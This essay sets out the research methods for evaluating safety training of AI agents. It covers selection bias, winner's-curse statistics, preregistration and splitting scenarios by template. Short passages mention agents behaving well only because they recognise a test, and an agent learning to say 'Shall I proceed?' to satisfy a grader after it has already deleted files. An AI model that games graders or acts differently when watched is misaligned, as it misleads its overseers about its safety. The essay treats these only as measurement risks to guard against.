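# Preventing selection effects when evaluating safety training for AI agents

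## How an evaluation of safety training works and where selection enters

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act in several steps. It can read files, send emails or change a database, and it uses the result of each step to decide what to do next. This means it can do harm directly, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. A safety training intervention is a change to a model's training data, objective or procedure meant to make its behaviour safer. An evaluation measures whether the intervention made the behaviour safer.

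Evaluating safety training involves many small decisions, and researchers often make some of them after seeing results. If they then report the best outcome, the training looks better than it is. This distortion is a selection effect, and it can arise without anybody cheating.

### The pipeline

Safe agents must carry out legitimate requests without causing harm, as well as refuse bad ones. Plaut (2026) gives three examples of legitimate requests in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. One user asks an agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't name the new dose. Another wants disk space freed, and a third wants firefighters sent to a burning building. The agent could cause harm in how it carries out these requests, for example by guessing the dose or deleting important files.

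Plaut's study also shows the usual order of work, which starts with scenarios. A scenario is a single test or training situation, with a task, tools and risks. Plaut took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a second language model simulates the tools, so no real patient record changes. Researchers often build several similar scenarios from a common pattern, called a template.

Next, agents attempt the scenarios. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps in one attempt, and the scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks and got 3,888 trajectories. A grader (a rule, a person or a model) then scores each trajectory. Plaut had two language models each score every trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

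The scores determine which trajectories become training data. Plaut kept pairs of trajectories on the same task whose scores differed by at least two points, which gave 11,073 safety pairs under one grader and 13,380 under the other. Other teams filter differently. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a language model produces the desired safe trajectory and a diagnostic model checks it; 28,705 trajectories passed. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) samples eight completions for each of 55 tasks, 440 in all, and filters them by whether they end the task with a properly formed message and do nothing else. It excludes another 15 tasks from the data.

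The next step is training, and one complete execution of the procedure is a training run. Each run has its own seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the data. Plaut trained four open models with direct preference optimization, which pushes a model towards the better trajectory in each pair and away from the worse one. In this study the seed also determined which 72 tasks were used for training and which 72 for testing, and Plaut repeated the whole procedure with three seeds.

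Finally, the trained agent attempts the test scenarios, a grader scores the trajectories, and the researcher compares the arms, which are conditions such as the trained model and an untrained baseline. Plaut used two graders and swapped them for testing, so a model trained on one grader's scores was tested with the other and could not raise its test scores by having learned the first grader's quirks. Safety training made the agents much safer, and on average 84% of the gain remained after a later round of training for helpfulness.

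### Where results can steer the choices

In an invented example, a team trains an agent to ask before it takes any irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending money. The team tests the agent on 240 scenarios, six from each of 40 templates. One template might be "free some disk space", with six scenarios that differ in the files, the wording and the tools. The team measures the unsafe-action rate, which is the share of trajectories in which the agent acts unsafely, here by taking an irreversible action without asking. Before training, the rate is 30%, so with one attempt per scenario the agent acts without asking in 72 of the 240.

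At each step the team can leave something open until results are in, and a respectable reason for the choice is never far away.

| Step | Choice still open after results | A reason that would sound fine |
|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios | Which scenarios stay in the test | "That template is unrealistic" |
| Generate trajectories | Which models supply the examples | "The first batch had too few safe ones" |
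| Grade and filter the data | How strict the filter is | "The loose filter let bad examples through" |
| Train | Which checkpoint (saved intermediate state) to test | "Later checkpoints refused harmless tasks" |
| Train | Which seeds count | "That run was unstable" |
| Run the test | The prompt and scaffold | "The old prompt confused the agent" |
| Grade | The grader | "The new one agrees better with our own reading" |
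| Compare | The metric | "Severity matters more than a raw count" |
| Compare | The baseline | "The old agent never had our safety prompt" |
| Report | Which model appears in the paper | "The larger model is the one people use" |

A specification is one full set of such choices, and a candidate is one version of the intervention that the team tries. The table omits many choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty, including some that are easy to overlook, such as how many tokens or turns each arm gets, how often to retry a failed attempt, and whether a refusal counts as a result or is excluded.

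The choice of grader or model can change the result of an evaluation. In Plaut's data, two graders scored the same trajectories, and one rated GPT-4.1 slightly safer than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, 1.77 to 1.67, while the other rated nano much safer, 1.72 to 1.34. Under one training setting, NeMo 12B kept 64% of its safety gain through helpfulness training, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept 105%, with the excess over 100% due to noise. A paper that tested only Qwen could have concluded that helpfulness training does no damage to safety. Plaut reports all four models and their average.

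Even the choice of baseline is a judgement call. Plaut computes the surviving share against a model trained only for helpfulness, arguing that the original model's score reflects its developers' earlier decisions. This is reasonable, but a different baseline would have given a different percentage.

### Selection without bad faith

A selection effect is the distortion that arises when researchers choose what to report by looking at the results. It works through luck. A measured unsafe-action rate reflects the agent's real tendency plus the accidents of this seed, these scenarios and this sampling of outputs. Whoever picks the lowest of several measured rates tends to pick one with good accidents, and those will not recur on new scenarios. (How large the distortion gets is a separate calculation.)

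It is natural to imagine somebody trying twenty analyses and hiding nineteen. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, think this picture misleads honest researchers into believing themselves safe. Write *y* for the data, φ for the choices in the analysis and *T* for the resulting test. Three procedures then look alike in a finished paper:

- *T*(*y*; φ): the researcher fixed φ before seeing the data.
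- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the researcher ran one analysis, but the data influenced which one.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): the researcher ran many analyses and reported the best.

Gelman and Loken claim that in much published work, researchers follow the second procedure but defend themselves against a charge of the third. Suppose the invented team sees that its trained agent asks before deleting files but still sends payments unasked. The team rereads the payment templates, finds that they really are a bit ambiguous, and drops them. If the agent had failed on deletions instead, the team would have read the deletion templates more closely. The team computed one number and hid nothing, but the number is still too favorable because the team chose which scenarios to include after seeing the results.

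Results shape the design of careful studies as well. Plaut expected the models to start out safe and become less safe with helpfulness training. They were unsafe from the start, so Plaut added a first stage of safety training. The open models also produced too few safe trajectories to learn from, so Plaut added proprietary OpenAI models to the data collection. The paper discloses both changes, so readers can tell that the final design was not the original plan. Averaging over seeds and graders also leaves less room for selecting a lucky result.

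### Leakage, invalid measures and recognised tests

Three other problems can also make safety training look better than it is, and they need different remedies.

Leakage occurs when information about the test reaches the training data or the design of the intervention. If the invented team trained on other scenarios from the same 40 templates, the agent might learn the templates and nothing more general. Leakage can invalidate a result without any selection, even if the team did a single run and would have reported it whatever the outcome.

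An invalid measure scores the wrong thing. On the scales Plaut used, an agent that refuses everything typically gets the full 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Ranking by the safety score alone would put that useless agent first. Plaut also points out that refusing may itself be unsafe in the firefighter scenario. Graders also use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The grading instructions in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories, include only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", with no degrees of severity.

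A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In that case, the measured rate correctly describes its behaviour during the test but not in ordinary use.

Repeating the evaluation on new scenarios helps distinguish selection from some other sources of error. If selection produced the reported gain, the gain should shrink towards its true value. A gain from leakage should also shrink, provided the new scenarios share nothing with the training data. The score will stay inflated if the measure is invalid, or if the model recognises tests and the new scenarios also look like tests. These problems can compound, because a team that picks the candidate with the lowest unsafe-action rate also favours anything that lowers that rate, including blanket refusal.

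### The replication crisis

Vaccaro notes that medicine required researchers to register clinical trials long before psychology did. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov dates from 2000. Psychology confronted the selection problem later, during the replication crisis. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment on 20 undergraduates in which those who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who had heard an instrumental track. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty. The experiment used real participants and legitimate statistics, but the researchers had not disclosed the choices that produced the result. In their simulations, combining four common kinds of flexibility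 raised the rate of false positives from the nominal 5% to 61%.

Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a significant result, not to malice. In about 30 articles, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Because each of these cut-offs is defensible, researchers can drift towards whichever one gives a significant result.

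Four years later, the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported replications of 100 published studies, done with the original materials where possible. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect in the replications was half the size of the original.

Selection need not explain the whole gap. The collaboration stresses that no single standard defines a successful replication, and the choice of standard made a large difference in a newer project. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives a replication rate of 49% for 164 papers from across the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports rates from 28.6% to 74.8%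 across thirteen ways of judging success. It adds that some decline was to be expected because the teams replicated only positive results. This is also a selection effect, since a collection of findings picked for being positive will contain more than its share of lucky ones.

The same programme gave the data from 100 papers to independent analysts, at least five for each paper, and let them decide how to analyse it. The Center for Open Science reports that only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, though 74% reached the same conclusion. These percentages describe studies of people, so they are not estimates for AI agents.

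In evaluations of safety training, too, competent analysts with the same question and data can make different reasonable choices and get different numbers.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Psychologists responded partly by separating exploratory research, which tries many things to find out what might be true, from confirmatory research, which tests a claim the researcher settled beforehand. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, call the freedom to try several methods and analyses vital for discovery, but want as little of it as possible in a confirmatory test. The reason, according to *Preregistration of exploratory research*, is that the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it.

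For safety training, this means using two sets of scenarios. The team may look at the development set as often as it likes while designing the intervention. It uses the confirmatory test set only once, for the final claim, and bases no choices on it. Trying forty candidates on the development set is normal, but reporting the winner's development score as the measured effect of the training is a mistake. This can happen by accident, because hindsight makes a finding feel like a prediction. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* also describes this risk.

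The labels can mislead. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* observes that people often confuse having a hypothesis in advance with planning the analysis in advance. The invented team believed from the first day that its training would lower the unsafe-action rate, but that doesn't protect against selection effects if the team chose the grader, the checkpoint and the scenarios after seeing the results.

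### Why agent experiments are more exposed

Vaccaro compares fields by how easily researchers can make another attempt and how many defensible ways they have to make it. Experiments on people offer many choices, but recruiting and paying participants slows each attempt. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric limit what researchers can vary. Experiments with agents are easy to rerun and also offer many choices.

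To show what this allows, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant first number pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Some showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and some showed more than people typically do. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that give the same result and present the agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor.

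Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration (a public, timestamped commitment to a plan) has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because anyone who distrusts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions of an experiment without readers knowing, and that rerunning published code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish. This seems right to the extent that readers never learn about the other versions. Cheap reruns do help a sceptic who is willing to vary the specification, but that leaves the checking to the person who knows least about what the researchers tried.

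Safety training only partly fits the thirty-second picture. Each of Plaut's training runs took roughly 20 GPU-hours, including evaluation, and the whole set took about 400 GPU-days. Few teams will train hundreds of extra models to find a good seed. Once a model exists, however, many of the choices in the table above again take little compute, because a team can regrade saved trajectories, drop a template or switch metrics without any new training. There are also many metrics to choose from. Among the benchmarks that *AgentDoG 1.5* covers, one reports a harm score and a refusal rate, another a safe rate, and several an attack success rate alongside measures of usefulness. Because training takes so much compute, a team also tends to have few seeds, so a single lucky run has a larger effect on the results it reports.

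## How much selection inflates a measured safety gain

A team that tries several versions of its safety training and reports the best one will usually overstate the gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For example, when a contract goes to the lowest bidder and every bidder estimates the cost with some error, the winner probably guessed too low and will probably lose money. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates and takes the top estimate at face value. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the size of the overstatement.

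### The best of ten useless candidates

Suppose the invented team tests on 72 of its 240 scenarios, six from each of 12 templates. The agent's true unsafe-action rate is 30%, but a rate measured on 72 scenarios will rarely come out at exactly 30%. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 72) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

Now suppose the team trains ten candidates and the training has no effect on any of them. Each has a true rate of 30%, but the ten measured rates differ by chance, and the team reports the lowest.

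To find out how low that will be, express each candidate's luck in standard errors, so that it behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that one draw falls below *x*, and *f*(*x*) for the height of the curve at *x*. The largest of *k* draws falls below *x* only if all *k* of them do, which has probability *F*(*x*)ᵏ. The average of the largest draw is then

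*eₖ* = *k* ∫ *x* *f*(*x*) *F*(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ d*x*,

and the best of *k* equally good candidates appears to improve on the baseline by about *eₖ* times the standard error.

Harter (1961) calculated *eₖ* to five decimal places for every *k* from 2 to 100. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives a few lines of Python for the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws, which is twice *eₖ*. The last column of this table is for errors that are partly shared between candidates, explained below.

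| Candidates tried | *eₖ* | Apparent gain, independent errors | Apparent gain, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13.5 points | 9.6 points |

With ten candidates, the reported rate averages about 21.7%, so training that had no effect appears to have cut unsafe actions by more than a quarter.

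The first ten candidates produce 8.3 points of false improvement, and the next ninety add only about five more. Trying only three candidates is therefore little protection on a test this small, although an automated search through a hundred or more does inflate the result further. People sometimes use √(2 ln *k*) as a shortcut for *eₖ*, but it is much too high for small searches. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) notes that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

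A larger test reduces the inflation only slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of scenarios. With 288 scenarios instead of 72, the best of ten useless candidates would still appear to gain 4.2 points.

### Correlated errors and chosen baselines

The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but they are usually correlated because the team tests all ten candidates on the same 72 scenarios. If those scenarios happen to be easy, every candidate looks good. This shared error moves all the candidates by the same amount, so only the error specific to each candidate contributes to the inflation from selection. If the errors correlate at ρ and the standard error is *s*, the apparent gain is *eₖ* × *s*√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten appears to gain 5.9 points instead of 8.3.

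A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible guess. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and compared competing rewrites on the same test items. Errors specific to individual rewrites made up roughly 44% to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.56. Errors might be more or less correlated across separately trained agents, so a team should estimate the correlation from its own results on each scenario.

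The standard error of 5.4 points is also calculated as if the 72 scenarios were unrelated, but they come from only 12 templates. If the agent always did the same thing in all six scenarios from a template, the test would contain only 12 independent observations. The standard error would then be 13.2 points, and the best of ten useless candidates would appear to gain about 20 points. The true standard error will normally be between 5.4 and 13.2 points.

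The calculation also assumes that the team knows the baseline rate exactly. In practice the team has to measure it, which makes any comparison noisier. But a single baseline run fixed in advance is as likely to come out too high as too low, so on average it doesn't add to the inflation.

The inflation is larger if the team also chooses among baseline runs. Suppose it runs the trained agent and the baseline three times each, and the training again has no effect. The team reports the best trained run because "the other two hadn't converged", and the worst baseline run because "it shows the problem most clearly". On average, the best of three is 0.85 standard errors too high and the worst of three is 0.85 too low. If the errors are independent, the average gap between them is 1.69 standard errors, or 9.1 points, which is more than the false improvement from choosing the best of ten candidates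 against a fixed baseline.

### Significance tests and other filters

Testing each candidate for significance does not prevent false positives when a team tries many candidates. Suppose each useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement. If ten candidates are all useless and their errors are independent, they all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one passes about 40% of the time. With twenty candidates, the figure is about 64%. Correlated errors lower these figures, but at a correlation of 0.5, ten candidates still give at least one false positive about 25% of the time, which is five times the rate for a single candidate.

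Selecting only candidates that pass the test also makes the exaggeration worse. With a known baseline, a candidate must score at least about 8.9 points below 30% to pass. A useless candidate has to be very lucky to do this, and those that pass show an average gain of 11.1 points. A stricter threshold would let fewer useless candidates through, but those that passed would show even larger gains.

The same thing can happen with only one candidate. Suppose the training makes the agent less safe by one standard error, 5.4 points, and the team reports the result only if the agent looks safer than before. The measurement would be unbiased if the team always reported it, but in the 16% of cases where the agent looks safer, the chance error averages 1.53 standard errors in the favourable direction. The team would then report an average improvement of 2.8 points for training that made the agent 5.4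 points less safe. Hu and Tang work out the general form of this case.

### When the candidates really differ

So far, every candidate has been equally good. Real candidates usually differ, and some of the winner's lead is then real.

Let *t* be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true effects and *s* the noise in measuring them. The measured effects vary for both reasons, so their variance is *t*² + *s*². If both the effects and the noise follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

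*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. When candidates share part of their error, *s* should include only the part they don't share.

The table applies this to the invented team, with ten candidates, independent noise of 5.4 points, and training that on average does nothing.

| Spread of true effects | Real share of the lead | Apparent gain of the winner | Real gain of the winner |
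|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 8.3 points | 0 points |
| 2 points | 12% | 8.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 points | 46% | 11.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 points | 77% | 17.5 points | 13.5 points |

An apparent gain of 8.9 points can therefore reflect a real gain of about one point. The team can't tell this from the winning score alone, because useless candidates produce similar scores. It needs an estimate of the noise to compare with the spread of the candidates' scores.

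In the bottom row, the search was worth doing because it found a candidate whose actual reduction in unsafe actions is 13.5 points, but the reported figure is still about 4 points too high. Gelman (2026) explains in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer hasn't necessarily made a bad decision, but a naive estimate of the decision's value will be too optimistic.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) quantifies, for experiments that compare several treatments, both the overstatement of the winner's performance and regret, which is how much worse the chosen treatment is than the best one available. In the bottom row of the table, the truly best candidate would cut the rate by 15.4 points on average, so the regret is just under 2 points. Taking the top scorer is usually a sensible way to keep regret low, because it uses all the data to make the choice.

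Berman and colleagues found no correction to the winner's score that worked best in every case. When the treatments differed a lot, the uncorrected score did best. When they were similar, choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its score on another did better. Corrections can also add so much variance that it becomes hard to tell whether the winner beats the existing treatment.

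Real differences between candidates shrink the overstatement, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected an error in their original simulation in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When three options have true values one standard error apart, someone who picks the top scorer chooses the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard errors on average, up from the 0.22 originally reported. For the invented team, that would be an overstatement of 2.9 points, even though it usually picks the right candidate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, for scores that accumulate over time, differences between candidates can reduce the selection bias but never increase it. With the noise held fixed, the figure for useless candidates is thus a reasonable worst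 case.

Even when accuracy varies widely between checkpoints of a training run, choosing among them may gain little. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics, and found that a run's best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points in accuracy. For 60 of the mathematics runs, they compared the last checkpoint with the one that had the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples. The selected checkpoints did only 0.01 points better on new questions, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Selection may therefore have a small benefit, but one far below 3.5 points.

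### How large the inflation is in practice

Hu and Tang also measured the inflation directly. In their main study, a language model wrote four new versions of its instruction, scored them on a selection set, and kept the best if it beat the current version. It repeated this many times with the same items. Hu and Tang then compared the final score on the selection set with accuracy on 600 items not used in the search.

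Across four settings, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This roughly fits the square-root rule, under which sixteen times as many items should cut the noise to a quarter. The match is only approximate because the simple formula covers one choice among candidates, while these loops made many choices on the same items.

The loops could also produce measured gains without any real improvement. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, runs with 16 items showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

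Hu and Tang tested their theory on the changes that loops accepted in their first round, when the items had not yet been used for any earlier choice. They took their estimate of the spread of true effects from a separate pilot study and accounted for loops accepting only changes that look better. The average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items (predicted 9.0), 3.2 with 64 items (predicted 3.8), and 0.1 with 256 items (predicted 1.3). The predictions matched individual settings much less closely. In one setting, the theory predicted 7.0 points and the researchers observed 12.9.

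So the formulas are good for judging whether a reported gain could be due to luck, but I wouldn't subtract their output from a single result and call the remainder the true effect. The share formula can also overestimate the winner's real improvement. This happened in Hu and Tang's experiments because some of the rewrites were catastrophically bad, which increased the spread of true effects without making the best candidates any better. The same is likely when a safety team's candidates include one that breaks the agent entirely.

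These experiments used classification and arithmetic tasks, and the models edited instructions rather than undergoing safety training. Hu and Tang expect agents whose behavior varies randomly between attempts to add noise, which would make the curse larger, all else being equal.

### Why running it again doesn't help

Rerunning the winning configuration may not reveal that selection inflated its score. If the team tests the same trained weights on the same 72 scenarios, the new score will probably be close to the first, which looks like a successful replication. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) warn in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that, in research that uses language models to label data, a rerun may reproduce a result because the researcher chose a configuration that produces it.

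A score depends partly on chance in the training seed, the scenarios and the sampling of outputs. A rerun on the same weights and scenarios repeats only the sampling. If sampling accounts for half the variance in the candidates' individual errors, the 8.3-point gain of the best of ten useless candidates would shrink to about 4.2 points on a rerun and stay there on further reruns. If the team makes the agent's outputs deterministic, a rerun would produce the same outputs and the same 8.3-point gain.

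Testing a chosen checkpoint on fresh scenarios removes the luck that comes from which scenarios were used to choose it. Chang and colleagues isolate this effect by splitting a test set in half at random, choosing a checkpoint on one half, and scoring it on both. The weights are identical, so if the gain is systematically larger on the half used to choose the checkpoint, the difference, which they call same-item optimism, is due to reusing those items.

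Whether the team also needs fresh training runs depends on its claim. If it wants to know how safe one set of weights is because it will deploy them, fresh scenarios are enough, since any benefit from a lucky seed is a real property of that model. But if the claim is that the training method makes agents safer, the lucky seed is part of what the team selected, and the next team to use the method won't get it. Results can vary between runs that differ only in their seed, so this claim requires new runs. The team has to report all of them, because reporting only the best would reintroduce selection bias.

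A fresh test removes the bias but doesn't make the result precise. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the loops' reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains people hope to find, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. Similarly, if the invented team tests its chosen agent on 72 fresh scenarios, the standard error is still about 5.4 points, so the result could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

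### Reporting the size of the search

If more searching produces better scores, a score means little without the amount of searching behind it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score as a function of the number of configurations they tried. A researcher who has tried fifty random settings can estimate from those same results what the best of five, ten or twenty would have been, with no further training. The estimate is

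*E*[best of *n*] = Σ *v* × (*P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − *P*(*V* < *v*)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over the observed scores *v*, and *P* is the share of configurations whose score *V* falls at or below *v*, or strictly below it. It uses the same step as the calculation of *eₖ*: the best of *n* is below a value only if all *n* are.

The ranking of methods could change along this curve. In one of their comparisons, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, beat a neural network at budgets of up to about ten trials and lost to it at larger ones. Two research teams could therefore report their results honestly and still reach opposite conclusions if one had run more trials than the other.

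*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) later showed that this estimator is biased low and offered an unbiased version. A more basic limitation for safety evaluations is that the curve describes scores on the data used for selection, so it rises even if no candidate has any effect. The first table above gives such a curve, with an apparent gain of 4.6 points after three candidates, 8.3 after ten and 13.5 after a hundred. A team can compare its own results with that curve, but a rising curve alone is no evidence that the search is finding safer agents.

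*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of a search budget but changes what the curve measures. For each budget, the curve shows how well the whole procedure would do if someone ran the search again and used whatever it returned on new data. For the invented team's useless candidates, that curve would be flat at an unsafe-action rate of 30%.

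## Splitting the scenarios before generating training data

A fresh test removes selection bias only if the team still has unused scenarios. In many fields, the data exist from the start, so researchers can easily set some aside. In safety training for agents, the team generates the training data by running models on scenarios, and a single scenario can produce dozens of trajectories. The team therefore has to assign each scenario to training or testing before running any models on them.

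### Why dividing finished trajectories fails

Suppose 27 models each attempt every scenario, as in Plaut's study, and a team then randomly assigns each trajectory to a training set (with 70% probability) or a test set. A scenario stays out of the test set only if all 27 of its trajectories land in the training set, which has a probability of 0.7²⁷, or about 1 in 15,000. Nearly every scenario therefore ends up in both sets, and the team tests its agent on scenarios it trained on. Randomly splitting preference pairs has the same effect, because many pairs come from the same task. Plaut's 11,073 safety pairs under one grader came from 144 tasks, or about 77 pairs per task.

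Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the choice of split can matter. Using about 4,400 sessions built from 80 tasks, Zavrak trained a classifier to detect whether an attacker had interfered with an agent's session. The same model was trained twice, once with sessions divided between training and test sets at random and once with all sessions from the same task kept together. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the classifier saw little more than which tools the agent had called, it scored 0.898 with the random split and 0.640 with the split by task, so almost two thirds of its apparent skill above guessing came from the random split. When it could also read the content of the calls, the scores were 0.992 and 0.891.

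Zavrak attributes this to different tasks using different tools, which lets a classifier learn to recognize each task instead of the attack. These figures are for a detector and may not carry over to a trained agent, but an agent could take a similar shortcut by learning which of its training tasks call for a question.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give a medical example of the same mistake. Researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but they had images from the same patients in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about cases that depend on the training data in the same way. Testing the invented team's agent on the 40 templates it trained on is therefore fair if it will only ever meet those templates, but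 most safety claims are broader.

### Other ways information crosses the split

Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, and describe this count as a lower bound. They distinguish eight types in three groups. In the first group, the researcher fails to separate training from test data, for example by leaving duplicates in both or by using the whole dataset to choose a model's inputs. In the second, the model uses information it shouldn't have, such as whether a patient takes a drug for high blood pressure when predicting whether the patient has high blood pressure. In the third, the test data don't represent the cases the claim is about. Most of these types have a counterpart in safety training.

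**Shared templates.** An agent that trains on one "free some disk space" scenario and meets another in the test may simply have learned to ask whenever somebody mentions disk space. For this reason, *DriftNet* (2026), which trains a detector for malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, uses a split in which no task template appears on two sides. Some benchmarks also contain matched variants. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), each adversarial scenario has a safe twin with the same task and tools but without the adversarial content, and both twins must stay on the same side. The general rule appears in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for web agents. Each example *i* gets a group label γᵢ before the split, and

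γᵢ = γⱼ ⇒ split(*i*) = split(*j*),

so two examples from the same group always go to the same side.

**Test examples in the generation prompt.** Whoever writes the prompts that produce training data can copy test content without noticing. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested an agent that answers business questions from a database. Lee divided 400 tasks so that each template family appeared in only one split, but test content still reached the agent through a list of synonyms that Lee wrote by hand. Five phrases in the list matched 16 of the 80 test tasks but no development or validation questions. Those 16 were the only ambiguous questions in the test, and recognising ambiguity was central to the paper's claim.

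Lee removed the phrases before running the test but doesn't claim this made the test clean, because knowledge of the test could have shaped other decisions. The paper describes the result as "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure". Lee also found that one worked example in a baseline's prompt came from the test split. The software had skipped this example without warning, which put the baseline at an unfair disadvantage by leaving it with no example of declining to answer.

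**Training data designed around test failures.** In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained a small model to withdraw planned actions when the evidence or authority behind them disappears, and to leave other actions alone. Five scenario generators supplied the training data, and six others supplied the harder tests. A model trained on the original data wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another source of support. Models trained on data that included such alternative sources made this mistake at most once. The new training data still excluded the held-out generators, but it covered one of the ideas they tested. Abouzahra points this out and adds that the training data had developed alongside earlier evaluations. The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn this rule from examples of it, but weaker evidence about how it handles rules that its training data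 don't cover.

**Filters tuned on test scores.** The invented team might build two training sets, one with a strict filter and one with a loose filter, train an agent on each, and keep the filter whose agent does better on the test. The test results then determine which training data the team uses, even though that data contains no test scenarios. This resembles using the whole dataset to choose a model's inputs, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage. The team should compare filters on the development set instead.

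If the same grader filters the training data and scores the test, its mistakes can inflate the test scores. Suppose it gives full marks to any trajectory that contains "Shall I proceed?", even if the agent has already deleted the files. The filter will favour such trajectories, the agent will learn to say the phrase, and the grader will reward it in the test. Using a different grader for the test helps if the two make different mistakes. If both follow the same written instructions, they may both make any mistake those instructions cause, so a person should also read a sample of the test trajectories.

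### How to make the split

The team starts by listing its templates. It should group scenarios by anything the agent could learn in one and reuse in another, including the task pattern and the trick that makes the scenario dangerous. If two templates describe the same situation in different words, the team merges them before the split. It then gives each template a neutral identifier such as T017.

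Next, the team assigns the templates with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of characters that is always the same for the same text. The team joins each template's identifier to a salt, a piece of text used only for this split, and hashes the result. It sorts the templates by their hashes. The first 12 go to the confirmatory test, the next 8 to development and the remaining 20 to training. With six scenarios per template, this gives 72, 48 and 120 scenarios. Anyone with the identifiers and the published salt can repeat the assignment.

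The salt has to be outside the team's control, because a team that can try many salts can keep one that gives a convenient split. The team could commit in advance to using, for example, the numbers from a named public lottery on a future date. The identifiers must be final before the draw, because renaming a template changes its hash.

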